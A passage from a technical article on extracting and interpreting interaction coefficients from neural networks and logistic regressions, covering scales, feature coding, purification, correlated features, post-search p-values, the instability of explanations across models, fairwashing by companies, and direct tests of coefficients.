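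For Simonsohn, whether to use probabilities or the coefficient depends on the question. Suppose a school texts parents when students miss homework. If the school wants to know how many more students will get an A, it should use probabilities, because students who would get an A anyway cannot improve their grade. If it treats grades only as a proxy for how involved students are in the class, it should use the coefficient.

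Averaging the changes in probability over all cases can hide how the interaction effect varies. Simonsohn gives an example in which the effect is 0.11 in one part of the range and −0.08 in another, but averages 0.015. He credits this objection to William Greene, whose paper, *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models* (Greene, 2010), suggests examining such effects without statistical tests.

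*The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term* (Puhani, 2012) connects the two scales for a common kind of policy study, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated group. The treatment effect is the four-point difference of the outcomes minus the four-point difference that would have occurred without the treatment. This equals the change made by adding the interaction term. In the loan example, the four-point difference is 0.477 with the term 1.5ab and 0.159 without it. Subtracting gives 0.318, which is also the rise from 0.500 to 0.818 when the term enters the formula. An analyst can therefore translate the coefficient into a change in probability without including the effect of the curve.

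The argument for the logit scale is stronger when the coefficient describes a network than when it describes data. A network with a sigmoid output adds up its last layer's signals to get a logit, so a zero interaction on that scale describes how the network computes its answer. Data have no last layer to set the scale, so the interaction depends on which model is fitted. Fitting a probit model to the four probabilities given by the logit −3 + 2a + b produces an interaction coefficient of about 0.12 instead of zero, and Simonsohn's "conceptual" interaction changes too.

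### Interactions that depend on the scale and those that don't

Even when effects are measured in probabilities, the sign of an interaction can depend on whether they are compared as ratios or as differences. In the loan model without an interaction term, a missed payment multiplies the probability of default by 5.7 if income is steady and by 4.2 if it has fallen, so the interaction is negative for ratios of probabilities. It is zero for ratios of odds and positive for differences in probability. Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019) found the same pattern in *Stata tip 134*, in an example with probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.19. They recommend reporting interactions both as ratios and as differences unless there is a strong theoretical reason to prefer one.

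Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, defended ratios with data on 2,211 American women. A college degree multiplied the odds of having a "high" occupation by 2.47 for white women and by about 3.65 for black women. But it raised the odds by 0.47 for white women and only 0.36 for black women, who started from lower odds. Buis considers both descriptions accurate. They disagree because the second uses differences in odds, which Dow and colleagues say researchers rarely take. Converted to probabilities, Buis's figures show nearly the same gain for both groups, 20 percentage points for white women and 21 for black women. The ratio between the two odds ratios, 1.48, also did not differ significantly from 1.

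Some interactions exist on every scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction "removable" if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. For example, taking logarithms turns the product of two positive numbers into a sum. No such transformation exists for a reversal, in which a treatment helps men on average but harms women. If a missed payment raises a network's logit for homeowners and lowers it for renters, it does the same to the probability, so a reader can conclude that the interaction exists without deciding which scale is right.

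The size of a refitted coefficient also depends on which other features are in the formula. Dow and colleagues note that adding features to a logistic regression rescales its odds ratios. Suppose the true logit is −3 + 2a + b + 4c, and half of all borrowers have c, independently of a and b. If an analyst leaves out c and fits a, b and ab to the labels, the coefficient of a falls from 2 to about 0.9, and ab gets a coefficient of about 0.15 although the true logit contains no interaction. This happens because averaging over borrowers with and without c flattens the curve. Fitting a network's logits by least squares avoids this problem, since leaving out an independent feature then changes only the constant.

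### One function, several codings

The coefficients also depend on which numbers stand for "yes" and "no". Consider a network that computes XOR, with a logit of 2 if exactly one of two features is present and −2 otherwise. With inputs coded 0 and 1, its formula is

−2 + 4a + 4b − 8ab.

With s and t for the same features coded −1 and 1, it is

−2st.

The main effects, 4 in one formula and 0 in the other, are consistent because they measure different quantities. The 4 is the effect of switching on a when b is absent. The 0 is half the average effect of switching on a, counting borrowers with and without b equally. That effect is a rise of 4 for borrowers without b and a fall of 4 for those with b, which average to 0. The coefficients −8 and −2 both give a four-point difference of −8, since st changes four times as much as ab in that comparison.

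The next table shows four ways to write the loan model with an interaction. All four give every borrower the same prediction.

| Joint term | Constant | Missed payment | Income | Joint term's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a missed payment and fallen income | −3 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 for a missed payment, fallen income or both | −3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 for a missed payment and steady income | −2 | 3.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
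| Product of features coded −1 and 1 | −1.125 | 1.375 | 0.875 | 0.375 |

In the third row, the income feature is 1 when income is steady. A bank could describe the first version as an extra penalty for borrowers with both problems, and the second as a discount for borrowers with at least one. Lengerich and colleagues make the same point with logical rules. AND and OR are each main effects plus XOR with a positive or negative weight, although they look like different interactions.

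The main effects of numerical features depend on where the scale has its zero. Suppose a model's logit includes 2m − 0.03 × m × age, where m is the number of missed payments. The coefficient 2 is the effect of a missed payment for a borrower aged zero. If the analyst centres age by subtracting 40, the expression becomes 0.8m − 0.03 × m × (age − 40), and 0.8 is the effect at age 40. The interaction coefficient stays at −0.03. Centring therefore makes the main effects easier to interpret without creating or removing an interaction.

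Moving the features' zero points can change how important an interaction seems. Lengerich and colleagues consider the function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with independent, normally distributed features of mean 0 and variance 1. Here the product accounts for a third of the variance. The same function equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, which has no separate main effects, so the product seems to account for all the variance.

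### Purification

Lengerich and colleagues propose a fixed rule, which they call "purification", for dividing a model into main effects and interactions. They write each pairwise interaction as a table and require every row and column to average zero, with each combination of values weighted by how common it is. This moves anything that a main effect could represent into the main effects and produces the functional ANOVA pieces described earlier.

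For the XOR network with 0/1 inputs, the interaction table starts with −8 for cases with both features and 0 elsewhere. If all four combinations are equally common, the row for cases with a averages −4. The algorithm adds 4 to both cells in that row and subtracts 4 from the main effect of a, which becomes zero. It then does the same for the columns and moves the averages of the main effects into the constant. These steps leave every prediction unchanged, and the table ends up with −2 where the features match and 2 where they differ, which is −2st.

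With equal weights, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. With unequal weights, correcting the columns can make the row averages nonzero again, so the algorithm repeats the passes until the remaining averages are negligible. If a model has interactions among more than two features, the algorithm starts with the highest-order interactions and moves their leftover averages into the lower-order terms. Lengerich and colleagues designed the method for models made of decision trees, whose outputs are constant within each cell of a table. An analyst could apply it to a network by first fitting such a model to the network's outputs.

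In a California housing example, the raw interaction of latitude and longitude in a boosted tree model put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, an effect that disappeared after purification. Purification also changed the main effect of blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measurement, in a model of deaths in intensive care. The software for that model fits main effects before interactions, but this order had not fully separated the two.

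The rule removes the ambiguity only after the analyst has chosen a distribution of inputs. If the two features in the XOR network are independent and a share q of cases has b, the purified effect of switching on a is 4 − 8q. This is 3.2 when q is 0.1, 0 when q is 0.5, and −3.2 when q is 0.9. The network and its four-point difference of −8 are the same in all three populations, but the "main effect of a" changes sign.

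Lengerich and colleagues found a milder version of this in a model that imitated COMPAS, a risk score used in American bail decisions. The strength of the model's main effects varied considerably with the assumed distribution. They recommend using the true distribution of the data, but an analyst can only estimate it, and the estimates are poor for rare combinations of feature values. An audit should therefore state the assumed distribution along with the coefficients, particularly if the network will be used on a different population of applicants.

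### Correlated terms

Purification settles how to write a function once it is known, but if features are correlated, the data may not determine the function well enough. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 borrowers, and the loan model with the 1.5ab term describes them correctly.

| Borrowers | Number |
|---|---|
| Neither feature | 7,000 |
| Missed payment only | 1,980 |
| Fallen income only | 20 |
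| Both | 1,000 |

The interaction coefficient depends on all four groups, and the 20 borrowers with only a fall in income contribute about 97 percent of its sampling variance. Its standard error is 0.70, nearly half of its true value of 1.5, even though the data set is large. The standard error for b is about the same. Yet the sum of the two coefficients, 2.5, has a standard error of only 0.10, because it depends only on the two groups with a missed payment, which are both large. The data therefore give a precise estimate of the sum, but not of how it is divided between the two coefficients. Replacing the two terms with 2.5b would change the predictions for only those 20 borrowers.

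Regularization, a penalty on large coefficients, determines how the total is divided between the two coefficients. If b and ab were identical in the data, ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, would split 2.5 into 1.25 and 1.25, because equal shares have the smallest sum of squares. The lasso penalizes the sum of the absolute values, which is 2.5 for every split into nonnegative parts, such as 1 and 1.5 or 0 and 2.5. Small chance variations in the data can then determine which term it keeps. Neither method's split is evidence of how the network or the borrowers behave.

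The lasso penalty can also favor keeping the pair and dropping a main effect. Suppose the true logit is −3 + 2a − 0.5b + 3ab. Replacing the last two terms with 2.5ab cuts their penalty from 3.5 to 2.5 and changes the predictions only for the 20 borrowers with fallen income alone. A reader would then conclude that a fall in income has no effect by itself, and would put the interaction at 2.5 instead of 3.

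The coefficients also depend on how the inputs are coded. If a network raises the logit by 1.5 only when both features are present, the formula for 0/1 inputs has one term, 1.5ab. With inputs coded as −1 and 1, it has two main effects and a product, each with a coefficient of 0.375. A lasso fitted to the 0/1 version can drop both main effects without fitting any worse, even though each feature changes the average output. For XOR, the −1/1 coding gives the shorter formula.

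Statisticians have long disagreed about such formulas. Tsang and colleagues trace the debate to John Nelder's 1977 "principle of marginality", which holds that analysts should not consider an interaction separately from its main effects. A later method, the hierarchical lasso, builds similar rules into its selection of terms. Keeping the main effects is useful in practice because the model can then make the same predictions however the analyst codes the features. A formula with only the product ab can represent an extra risk for borrowers with both features, but if the analyst recodes income so that 1 means "steady", a formula with only the new product cannot represent that risk.

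Unlike a dataset of borrowers, the network will produce an output for any input, so an analyst who wants to describe the network can query it for thousands of cases with a fall in income and no missed payment. GLIDER, the method by Tsang and colleagues for ad-click networks mentioned earlier, uses this idea and switches features on and off at random so that they are not correlated. Such queries determine the split between b and ab precisely. But the network learned its output for that group from only 20 people, so the coefficient may describe behaviour that hardly ever affects a real decision.

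### Claims about the network, the data and causes

A reader may take a coefficient of 1.5 for ab as a claim about how the network scores borrowers, how often borrowers default, or what would happen if a borrower's circumstances changed, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

An imitated coefficient can support a claim about the network if fidelity is high and the terms are not strongly correlated. A translated coefficient can do so if the polynomial is accurate for the inputs in question. These coefficients are more suitable than refitted ones for explaining why a bank's network refused a loan, because refitting can remove an interaction that the network used.

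Refitted coefficients can support claims about how the odds of the outcome vary with the features in the population that supplied the labels, given the other terms in the formula. Imitated coefficients support such claims only as far as the network is right. When the refitted and imitated coefficients of the same term differ, as with the earlier 0.85 and 1.5, the difference can alert an analyst to an error in the network.

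None of the three kinds of coefficient supports a claim about cause and effect by itself. Suppose one borrower in ten has lost a job. A missed payment and a fall in recorded income each occur in 80 percent of these borrowers and 10 percent of everyone else, independently of each other within each group. The default rate is 60 percent after a job loss and 5 percent otherwise, and neither the missed payment nor the fall in income affects it. A logistic regression on these two features, a and b, would still give ab a coefficient of 0.86, because having both is a much stronger sign of a job loss than having one. A good network would learn the same interaction. A lender that helped a borrower make one payment would change the network's prediction but not the risk of default.

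The coefficient describes a causal effect on the network's output, since changing an input changes the score. To extend this claim to borrowers, an analyst needs an experiment or a convincing argument that no hidden cause, such as a job loss, is responsible for the pattern. Even then, two causes can interact on one scale but not on another. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines causal interactions separately for differences in probability, log probabilities and log odds.

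### P-values after a search

Standard statistical software calculates a p-value as if the analyst had chosen the formula before seeing the data. That assumption fails for a refitted model whose terms came from a network trained on the same labels. If the network has learned a chance pattern in those labels, the detector may shortlist it, and the regression will find it again in the same labels.

If none of the 45 pairs among ten features interacts and the tests are independent, the smallest p-value falls below 0.05 about 90 percent of the time, and the largest estimated coefficient is typically about 2.4 standard errors from zero. An analyst who reports only the pair with the smallest p-value will therefore usually report a "significant" interaction, with a coefficient that is far too large. A network-based search may not be equivalent to 45 separate tests, but it selects for chance patterns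 in the same way. The same problem arises when an analyst tries several shapes for each term, as Havrylenko and Heger did with squares and products, and reports the p-value of the best.

Sample splitting removes this bias. The analyst trains the network, runs the detector and chooses the form of every term on one part of the data, then fits the logistic regression to the other part. Chance patterns in the first part are no more likely than any others to appear in the second, so the p-values for the chosen terms are valid if the model's other assumptions hold. If the shortlist contains ten terms, the analyst must still allow for ten tests, for example by requiring a p-value below 0.005 instead of 0.05.

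Splitting the data in half makes standard errors about 41 percent larger than with the full data, and leaves the network fewer cases to learn from. The shortlist also depends on which cases happened to land in the first half. Splitting doesn't solve problems of scale, coding or hidden causes. With enough borrowers, the interaction of 0.86 in the job-loss example would still pass the test.

The usual p-values mean very little for coefficients fitted to imitate a network, because the network's outputs contain no random error and an analyst can generate as many as they like. With a million queries, almost any nonzero coefficient becomes "significant". The important uncertainty is whether a network trained on other data would have learned the same interaction. Gao and Sun's LENS method checks this directly with a second model trained on separate data.

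## Do the explanations hold up when they are tested?

If a network has learned an interaction, a second detector should also find it, and a second training run should usually produce it again. Changing the two interacting inputs should also change the network's output as the interaction's coefficient predicts. Researchers have run tests like these, but often on single features, or on trees and regressions instead of networks.

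### Looking with another method

Several groups have searched the same 678,013 French motor insurance policies for interactions. Havrylenko and Heger applied the procedure from their artificial test, which ranks pairs by the weights of a network trained on top of an existing formula. For comparison, they trained boosted trees on top of the same formula and ranked the pairs with Friedman's H-statistic. For features i and j, this is

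H² = Σ (PDᵢⱼ − PDᵢ − PDⱼ)² / Σ PDᵢⱼ²

The partial dependence PDᵢⱼ is the model's average output with features i and j fixed at one case's values while the other features vary as they do in the data. PDᵢ and PDⱼ are the same averages with only one feature fixed. The analyst centers each of the three at zero and sums over the cases. For the loan model with the 1.5ab term and four equal groups, H² is 0.05 because the interaction accounts for 5 percent of the logit's variance.

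The table compares the two rankings with the five pairs that an earlier study of the same policies reported. The bonus-malus level is a driver's discount or surcharge based on past claims.

| Pair | Rank from weights | H-statistic (rank) | In the earlier study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle age, bonus-malus | 1 | 0.07 (5) | No |
| Vehicle age, fuel type | 2 | 0.34 (1) | Yes |
| Bonus-malus, fuel type | 3 | 0 | No |
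| Bonus-malus, region | 5 | 0 | No |
| Bonus-malus, brand | 6 | 0.10 (4) | No |
| Vehicle age, brand | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| Driver's age, bonus-malus | 9 | 0.17 (3) | Yes |
| Driver's age, region | 15 | 0.27 (2) | No |
| Engine power, vehicle age | 22 | 0 | Yes |
| Engine power, brand | 26 | 0 | Yes |

The top pair by weights ranked only fifth by the H-statistic, and two of the earlier study's pairs ranked 22nd and 26th by weights. The nine features form 36 pairs, so five pairs drawn at random would be expected to have an average rank of 18.5. The earlier study's five pairs have an average rank of 13.2, which is not much better. Only two pairs did well in all three searches: vehicle age with fuel type, and driver's age with bonus-malus.

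This comparison changes both the model and the detector. Apart from rounding error, the H-statistic was zero for every pair outside its top five, which suggests that the boosted trees had not learned those interactions. The trees also had a lower deviance on the test policies than the network (0.343 against 0.364), so there is no obvious reason to prefer the network's list. Computing the H-statistic on the network would show how much of the disagreement comes from the detectors.

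The ranking by weights also looks suspicious because all of its top ten pairs include vehicle age or bonus-malus, although only 15 of the 36 possible pairs do. A feature with large weights into many hidden units gets a high score when paired with almost any other feature, as happened in Havrylenko and Heger's artificial data. The ranking may therefore reflect two influential features more than ten separate interactions.

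Havrylenko and Heger then fitted a small regression for each of the ten pairs, and the best pair depended on the criterion. AIC, which adds a penalty of 2 per coefficient, was lowest for bonus-malus and region. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, was lowest for vehicle age and fuel type. BIC's penalty per coefficient is the logarithm of the number of records, about 13 here. The bonus-malus and region pair needs about 22 coefficients, so its penalty is about 44 under AIC and 290 under BIC.

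All ten regressions had the same deviance on the test policies, 0.3696, compared with 0.3749 for the original formula. Ten different interactions are unlikely to improve the predictions by the same amount, so most of the improvement probably came from something the regressions shared, such as a change in the overall level of predicted claims. On this evidence, none of the ten pairs stands out as the missing interaction.

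Richman and colleagues searched the same policies in another way. They froze a generalized additive model without interactions, trained one interaction unit on top of it for each pair of variables, and ranked the pairs by how much each unit improved predictions for new policies. Bonus-malus and brand ranked first, then bonus-malus and region. When they added the top pair and repeated the procedure, driver's age and bonus-malus ranked first. The order therefore depends on which interactions the formula already contains.

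The methods give conflicting results even though interactions clearly improve predictions on these data. The loss on new policies, in Richman and colleagues' units, was 25.45 for a constant prediction, 23.96 for the additive model and 23.67 for an average of ten of their pairwise networks. Interactions therefore reduced the loss by about a fifth as much as the main effects did.

Richman and colleagues also computed the H-statistic for a fitted model and got much the same leading pairs in a different order. They warn that partial dependence is unreliable when features are highly correlated, because it then averages in predictions for unrealistic combinations, such as an 18-year-old with the largest discount, which takes years of claim-free driving to earn. The training data contained no such drivers, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations.

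### Training again, or training a different model

Jia and colleagues found that about two of TabDistill's eight interactions changed when it made fewer queries to the same network. Liu and colleagues ran DNN2LR ten times but didn't report whether it produced the same crosses each time. Most of the evidence on retraining concerns single features.

*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the five most important features, by SHAP value, across models retrained with 20 random seeds on data with 47 features. The overlap between two runs is the number of top-five features they share, divided by the number that appear in either list. It averaged 0.38 for a neural network, or two to three shared features out of five. For two kinds of tree ensemble it averaged 0.76 and 0.80, or more than four out of five. If a network's most important features change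 this much between runs, its most important feature pairs probably change at least as much.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) examines how correlated features make such rankings especially unstable. In one of its experiments, 50 models had the same training data and test cases and differed only in their random seeds. The order of importance was unstable for 23 percent of feature pairs, and for 37 percent when the split between training and test cases also varied.

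Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set*, studied interactions directly. A Rashomon set contains all the models that predict almost as well as a given reference model. To score a pair of features in one model, Li and colleagues replace the features' values with random ones and record how much the loss rises:

score = rise with both replaced − rise with only i replaced − rise with only j replaced

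They started with a small neural network that predicts reoffending from data on 7,214 defendants in Florida. They collected near-equal models in three ways: retraining the network with new seeds, disturbing its trained weights, and rescaling its inputs. For the rescaling, they multiplied an input by a larger or smaller factor until the loss passed the tolerance. The table gives the range of scores in units of 0.00001.

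| Pair | New seeds | Disturbed weights | Rescaled inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, race | −0.8 to 0.6 | −26 to 11 | −89 to 207 |
| Age, prior offences | −1.0 to 1.2 | −17 to 14 | −122 to 198 |
| Age, current charge | −1.2 to 1.6 | −30 to 35 | −257 to 268 |

Every range includes zero, so even the sign of the score depends on the model. For age and current charge, the range from rescaled inputs is about 180 times as wide as the range from new seeds. An analyst who retrains a network a few times and gets similar scores has therefore seen only a small part of the range consistent with the data. But the rescaling search is designed to find extremes, and ordinary training might never produce the models it finds.

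A change of sign in the score is also weaker evidence than a change of sign in a coefficient, because the score measures changes in loss and can be nonzero even in a model without interactions. Suppose a model computes x₁ + x₂ without error, from independent features with variance 1. With root mean squared error, the loss that Li and colleagues use to illustrate their method, replacing one feature raises the loss by 1.41 and replacing both raises it by 2. The score is 2 − 2.83 = −0.83, even though the features don't interact.

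In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained an accurate network on data from a known function. The network's interaction scores separated true pairs from false ones hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.56. For each pair they examined, they found a model in the Rashomon set with a strong interaction. The range of scores thus showed which interactions were possible, but not which ones were in the function.

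Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found similar disagreement among models that people can read directly. They fitted additive models without interactions to data on 6,172 defendants from the same Florida county. A smooth-spline model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending, while a version of the explainable boosting machine showed almost none, even though the two models had nearly equal AUCs (0.743 and 0.745).

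At every step, this boosting machine chooses the feature that reduces the error most. Race has a modest effect that other features can partly capture, so the machine seldom chooses it. The standard boosting machine (AUC 0.743) takes the features in turn and does show an effect of race. Chang and colleagues see no easy way to tell which model is causally right, but they prefer the standard one for revealing possible bias. An interaction can disappear from a sparse logistic regression in the same way if another term predicts nearly as well.

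*CASHomon Sets* (2026) gives an extreme example among short decision trees. Two yes/no features derived from the number of prior offences range from irrelevant to most important across trees of nearly equal accuracy. Presumably a tree that uses one of them would gain little accuracy from the other.

Explanations also depend on the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP values of models that predicted the same class. In 35.4 percent of 93,510 comparisons across 24 data sets, the rank correlation between the two explanations was below 0.5. The SHAP values of tree models were closer to those of other tree models than to those of linear models. The paper attributes this gap to interactions, since a linear model without product terms has to spread a joint effect over separate features.

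Models that predict the same class can still give different probabilities, as the loan network and its shrunken copy did. SHAP values depend only on a model's outputs and the distribution of the inputs, so models with identical outputs everywhere would have identical SHAP values. The disagreement in SHAP values must come from differences in the outputs that do not change the predicted class. A logistic regression that matches its network on every label may therefore yield different explanations of the decisions.

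Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2023), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose reporting only what all the good models agree on. For example, an explanation ranks income above age only if every good model does, and leaves the two unranked if the models differ. Applying this rule to interactions would remove all three pairs in the table above.

A consensus also covers only the models that someone has found. Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) point out in *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* that ten yes/no features allow more than 9 × 10²⁰ decision trees of depth four, too many to check. In a follow-up, *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability*, they recommend collecting a small set of good models whose explanations differ as much as possible.

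### Comparing with a known truth

Agreement between methods doesn't prove they are right, so some researchers simulate data in which they know the interaction. Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, based their simulation on 47,770 Swedish adults. In the simulated data, a healthy diet multiplied the odds of death by 0.75 for men and by a lower number for women. The researchers generated 1,000 data sets for each of three sizes of this difference.

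They fitted each data set with a logistic regression that included the correct product term. They also trained boosted trees without specifying any interaction, then averaged the SHAP values for diet within each combination of diet and sex. They used these averages to calculate one odds ratio for men and another for women.

| Odds ratio for women | Regression: interaction significant | Regression: right sign | SHAP: right sign |
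|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 28% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.65 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Orsini and colleagues conclude that SHAP values are better at detecting larger interactions, but the detection rates they report, 28, 83 and 100 percent, come from the significance test in the logistic regression. They scored the SHAP values only on whether the sign was right, which is a much easier test. An estimate that typically lies 1.4 standard errors from zero is significant in about 28 percent of studies but has the right sign in about 92 percent.

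Every scenario in the simulation also included an interaction. The SHAP-based odds ratios for men and women will almost always differ a little, so the method would report a direction for the interaction even if diet worked equally well for both. The simulation therefore can't show how often the method reports an interaction that doesn't exist.

The SHAP values understated the interaction. In the real Swedish data, the regression gave odds ratios of 0.75 for men and 0.70 for women, while the SHAP values gave 0.74 and 0.72. Orsini and colleagues note that the two kinds of odds ratio are mathematically different. Algebra shows that SHAP divides the effect of a product equally between its two features, so half of the interaction between diet and sex appears in the values for sex, which this calculation leaves out.

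If diet and sex are independent, exact SHAP values for the fitted regression would give odds ratios of about 0.74 and 0.71, almost the same as those from the trees, so the trees evidently learned an interaction of roughly the right size. Estimating the coefficient from the SHAP-based odds ratios would give about half its value.

In a different test with a known truth, Chang and colleagues kept the features of real data sets but generated new labels from additive models they had chosen. They then checked how well each fitting method recovered the curves. A method did best when the labels came from a model of its own type. Boosted trees, for example, showed an abrupt jump in risk at a systolic blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. Splines were the most likely to predict well while getting the curves wrong. Part of an accurate additive model's explanation can therefore come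 from the shape of its terms, as it did with Havrylenko and Heger's product x₅x₆.

### When someone wants a particular explanation

If many formulas fit almost equally well, a company can deliberately choose the one that makes it look best. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues named this practice "fairwashing" in 2019. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for a short list of if-then rules that agrees closely with an unfair model but looks fairer. It found such lists on data about income and reoffending.

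An invented example shows why high fidelity does not guarantee a reliable explanation. A bank's network refuses every applicant with two or more missed payments. It also refuses applicants from a minority group who have missed exactly one, so group membership and missed payments interact. The group makes up 10 percent of applicants. Both inside and outside the group, 20 percent of applicants have missed one payment and 10 percent have missed two or more.

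The bank's published explanation is a simple model that refuses anyone with two or more missed payments. The model's decisions differ from the network's only for group members with one missed payment, who are 2 percent of all applicants.

| | Network | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in the minority group | 30% | 10% |
| Refusals among everyone else | 10% | 10% |
| Agreement on all applicants | | 98% |
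| Agreement in the minority group | | 80% |

An auditor who checks only overall fidelity will see 98 percent and a formula that ignores group membership. The auditor can find the problem by measuring fidelity for each group, but only if they know who belongs to which group. They can also test the network directly by changing the group membership of applicants with one missed payment and counting how many decisions change. If the network infers the group from postcodes, the auditor has to change the postcodes instead.

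A third defence is to let the auditor choose the cases and fit the extracted model. The bank then cannot search through hundreds of formulas and publish the most flattering one. Even so, an honest auditor could miss the interaction by using a method that favours short formulas. The boosting machine showed almost no effect of race, though nobody had designed it to deceive.

### Can people use the coefficients?

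A correct coefficient is still a poor explanation if its readers draw the wrong conclusions from it. In the JPMorgan survey by Dervovic and colleagues, participants were much better at estimating changes in probability when a straight line replaced the sigmoid. The 36 participants came from 101 people whom Dervovic and colleagues had invited, and the survey presented six scenarios after three training examples. The straight-line version used this formula:

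p = 0.5 + logit/5.2, cut off at 0 and 1

The straight line helped less with the direction of a change, raising the share of correct answers by 3 to 16 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). At the end, 13 participants said the straight-line version was easier to use and one preferred the logistic regression. Most chose neither, so apparently many participants who answered correctly had not found the task easy.

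The straight-line version is only slightly less accurate, lowering the AUC by at most about 0.003 in tests on public credit and bankruptcy data. But it turns every probability below about 7 percent into 0 percent and every probability above about 93 percent into 100 percent. In the loan model, borrowers with neither feature have a 4.7 percent chance of default, which the straight-line version reduces to 0. A lender could accept that error when deciding whom to refuse, but not when setting interest rates.

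None of the models in the study had an interaction term, and the two earlier user studies that Dervovic and colleagues consider closest to theirs did not deal with probabilities. Interactions would probably make the direction and size of a change harder to predict. Many participants seem to have worked out the direction from the sign of the coefficient. In the earlier XOR formula, −2 + 4a + 4b − 8ab, this method would give the wrong direction for a whenever b is on.

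### Changing two inputs at once

The most direct test of an interaction coefficient is to change both inputs and see what the network does. An analyst takes a real case, calculates the four-point difference of the network's logits and compares it with the coefficient's prediction, which is

b₁₂ × change in x₁ × change in x₂.

For features that change from 0 to 1, the prediction is the coefficient. The additive copy of the loan network has an R² of 0.95 but fails this test, because it predicts 0 where the network gives 1.5.

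Testing a single case is not enough for numerical features. For the earlier unit max(0, x₁ + x₂), the best product term has a coefficient of 0.6 for inputs between −1 and 1. If both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the coefficient predicts an interaction effect of 0.6, but the unit's actual effect is 0. If both rise from −0.5 to 0.5, the prediction is again 0.6, but the actual effect is 1. The coefficient is a reasonable average but wrong in both cases. The analyst should repeat the test with many cases and several sizes of change, then report the typical error and how often the sign was right.

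The responses can also vary because a third feature takes part in the interaction, as in the earlier product abc. A wide spread between cases then indicates that no single pairwise coefficient can describe the network.

Some of the test's four inputs may be combinations that rarely occur, such as a drop in income without a missed payment among the 10,000 borrowers in the earlier example. The analyst should report results for such combinations separately. The test also applies only to imitated and translated coefficients, because refitted ones describe the data instead of the network.

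Published studies of extracted models come close to this test. Kang and colleagues used recovered interactions to predict a language model's output for new combinations of hidden words, and Ma and colleagues did the same for new combinations of features inside such models. Both studies intervened on many inputs at once but scored the whole formula, so accurate main effects could mask errors in some coefficients. Li and colleagues replaced two inputs separately and together, as the test requires, but recorded the loss and had no coefficient to compare it with.

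Liu and colleagues judged DNN2LR's logistic regressions by how well they predicted the labels, and Havrylenko and Heger judged their insurance formulas the same way. Morala and colleagues compared the predictions of their polynomials with those of their networks. None of them reports checking individual interaction coefficients against how the network's output changes when the two features are changed separately and together. The amount of computation is very unlikely to be the reason, since testing 20 pairs on 1,000 cases takes at most 80,000 network outputs, which is little work for a small network on tabular data.

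Tan and colleagues planted an artificial bump in the effect of humidity, and a similar approach could provide an even stronger test. An analyst could add an interaction of known size to the labels, train a new network, and use the four-point difference to confirm that the network has learned the interaction. The analyst could then check whether the extracted coefficient changes by the right amount.
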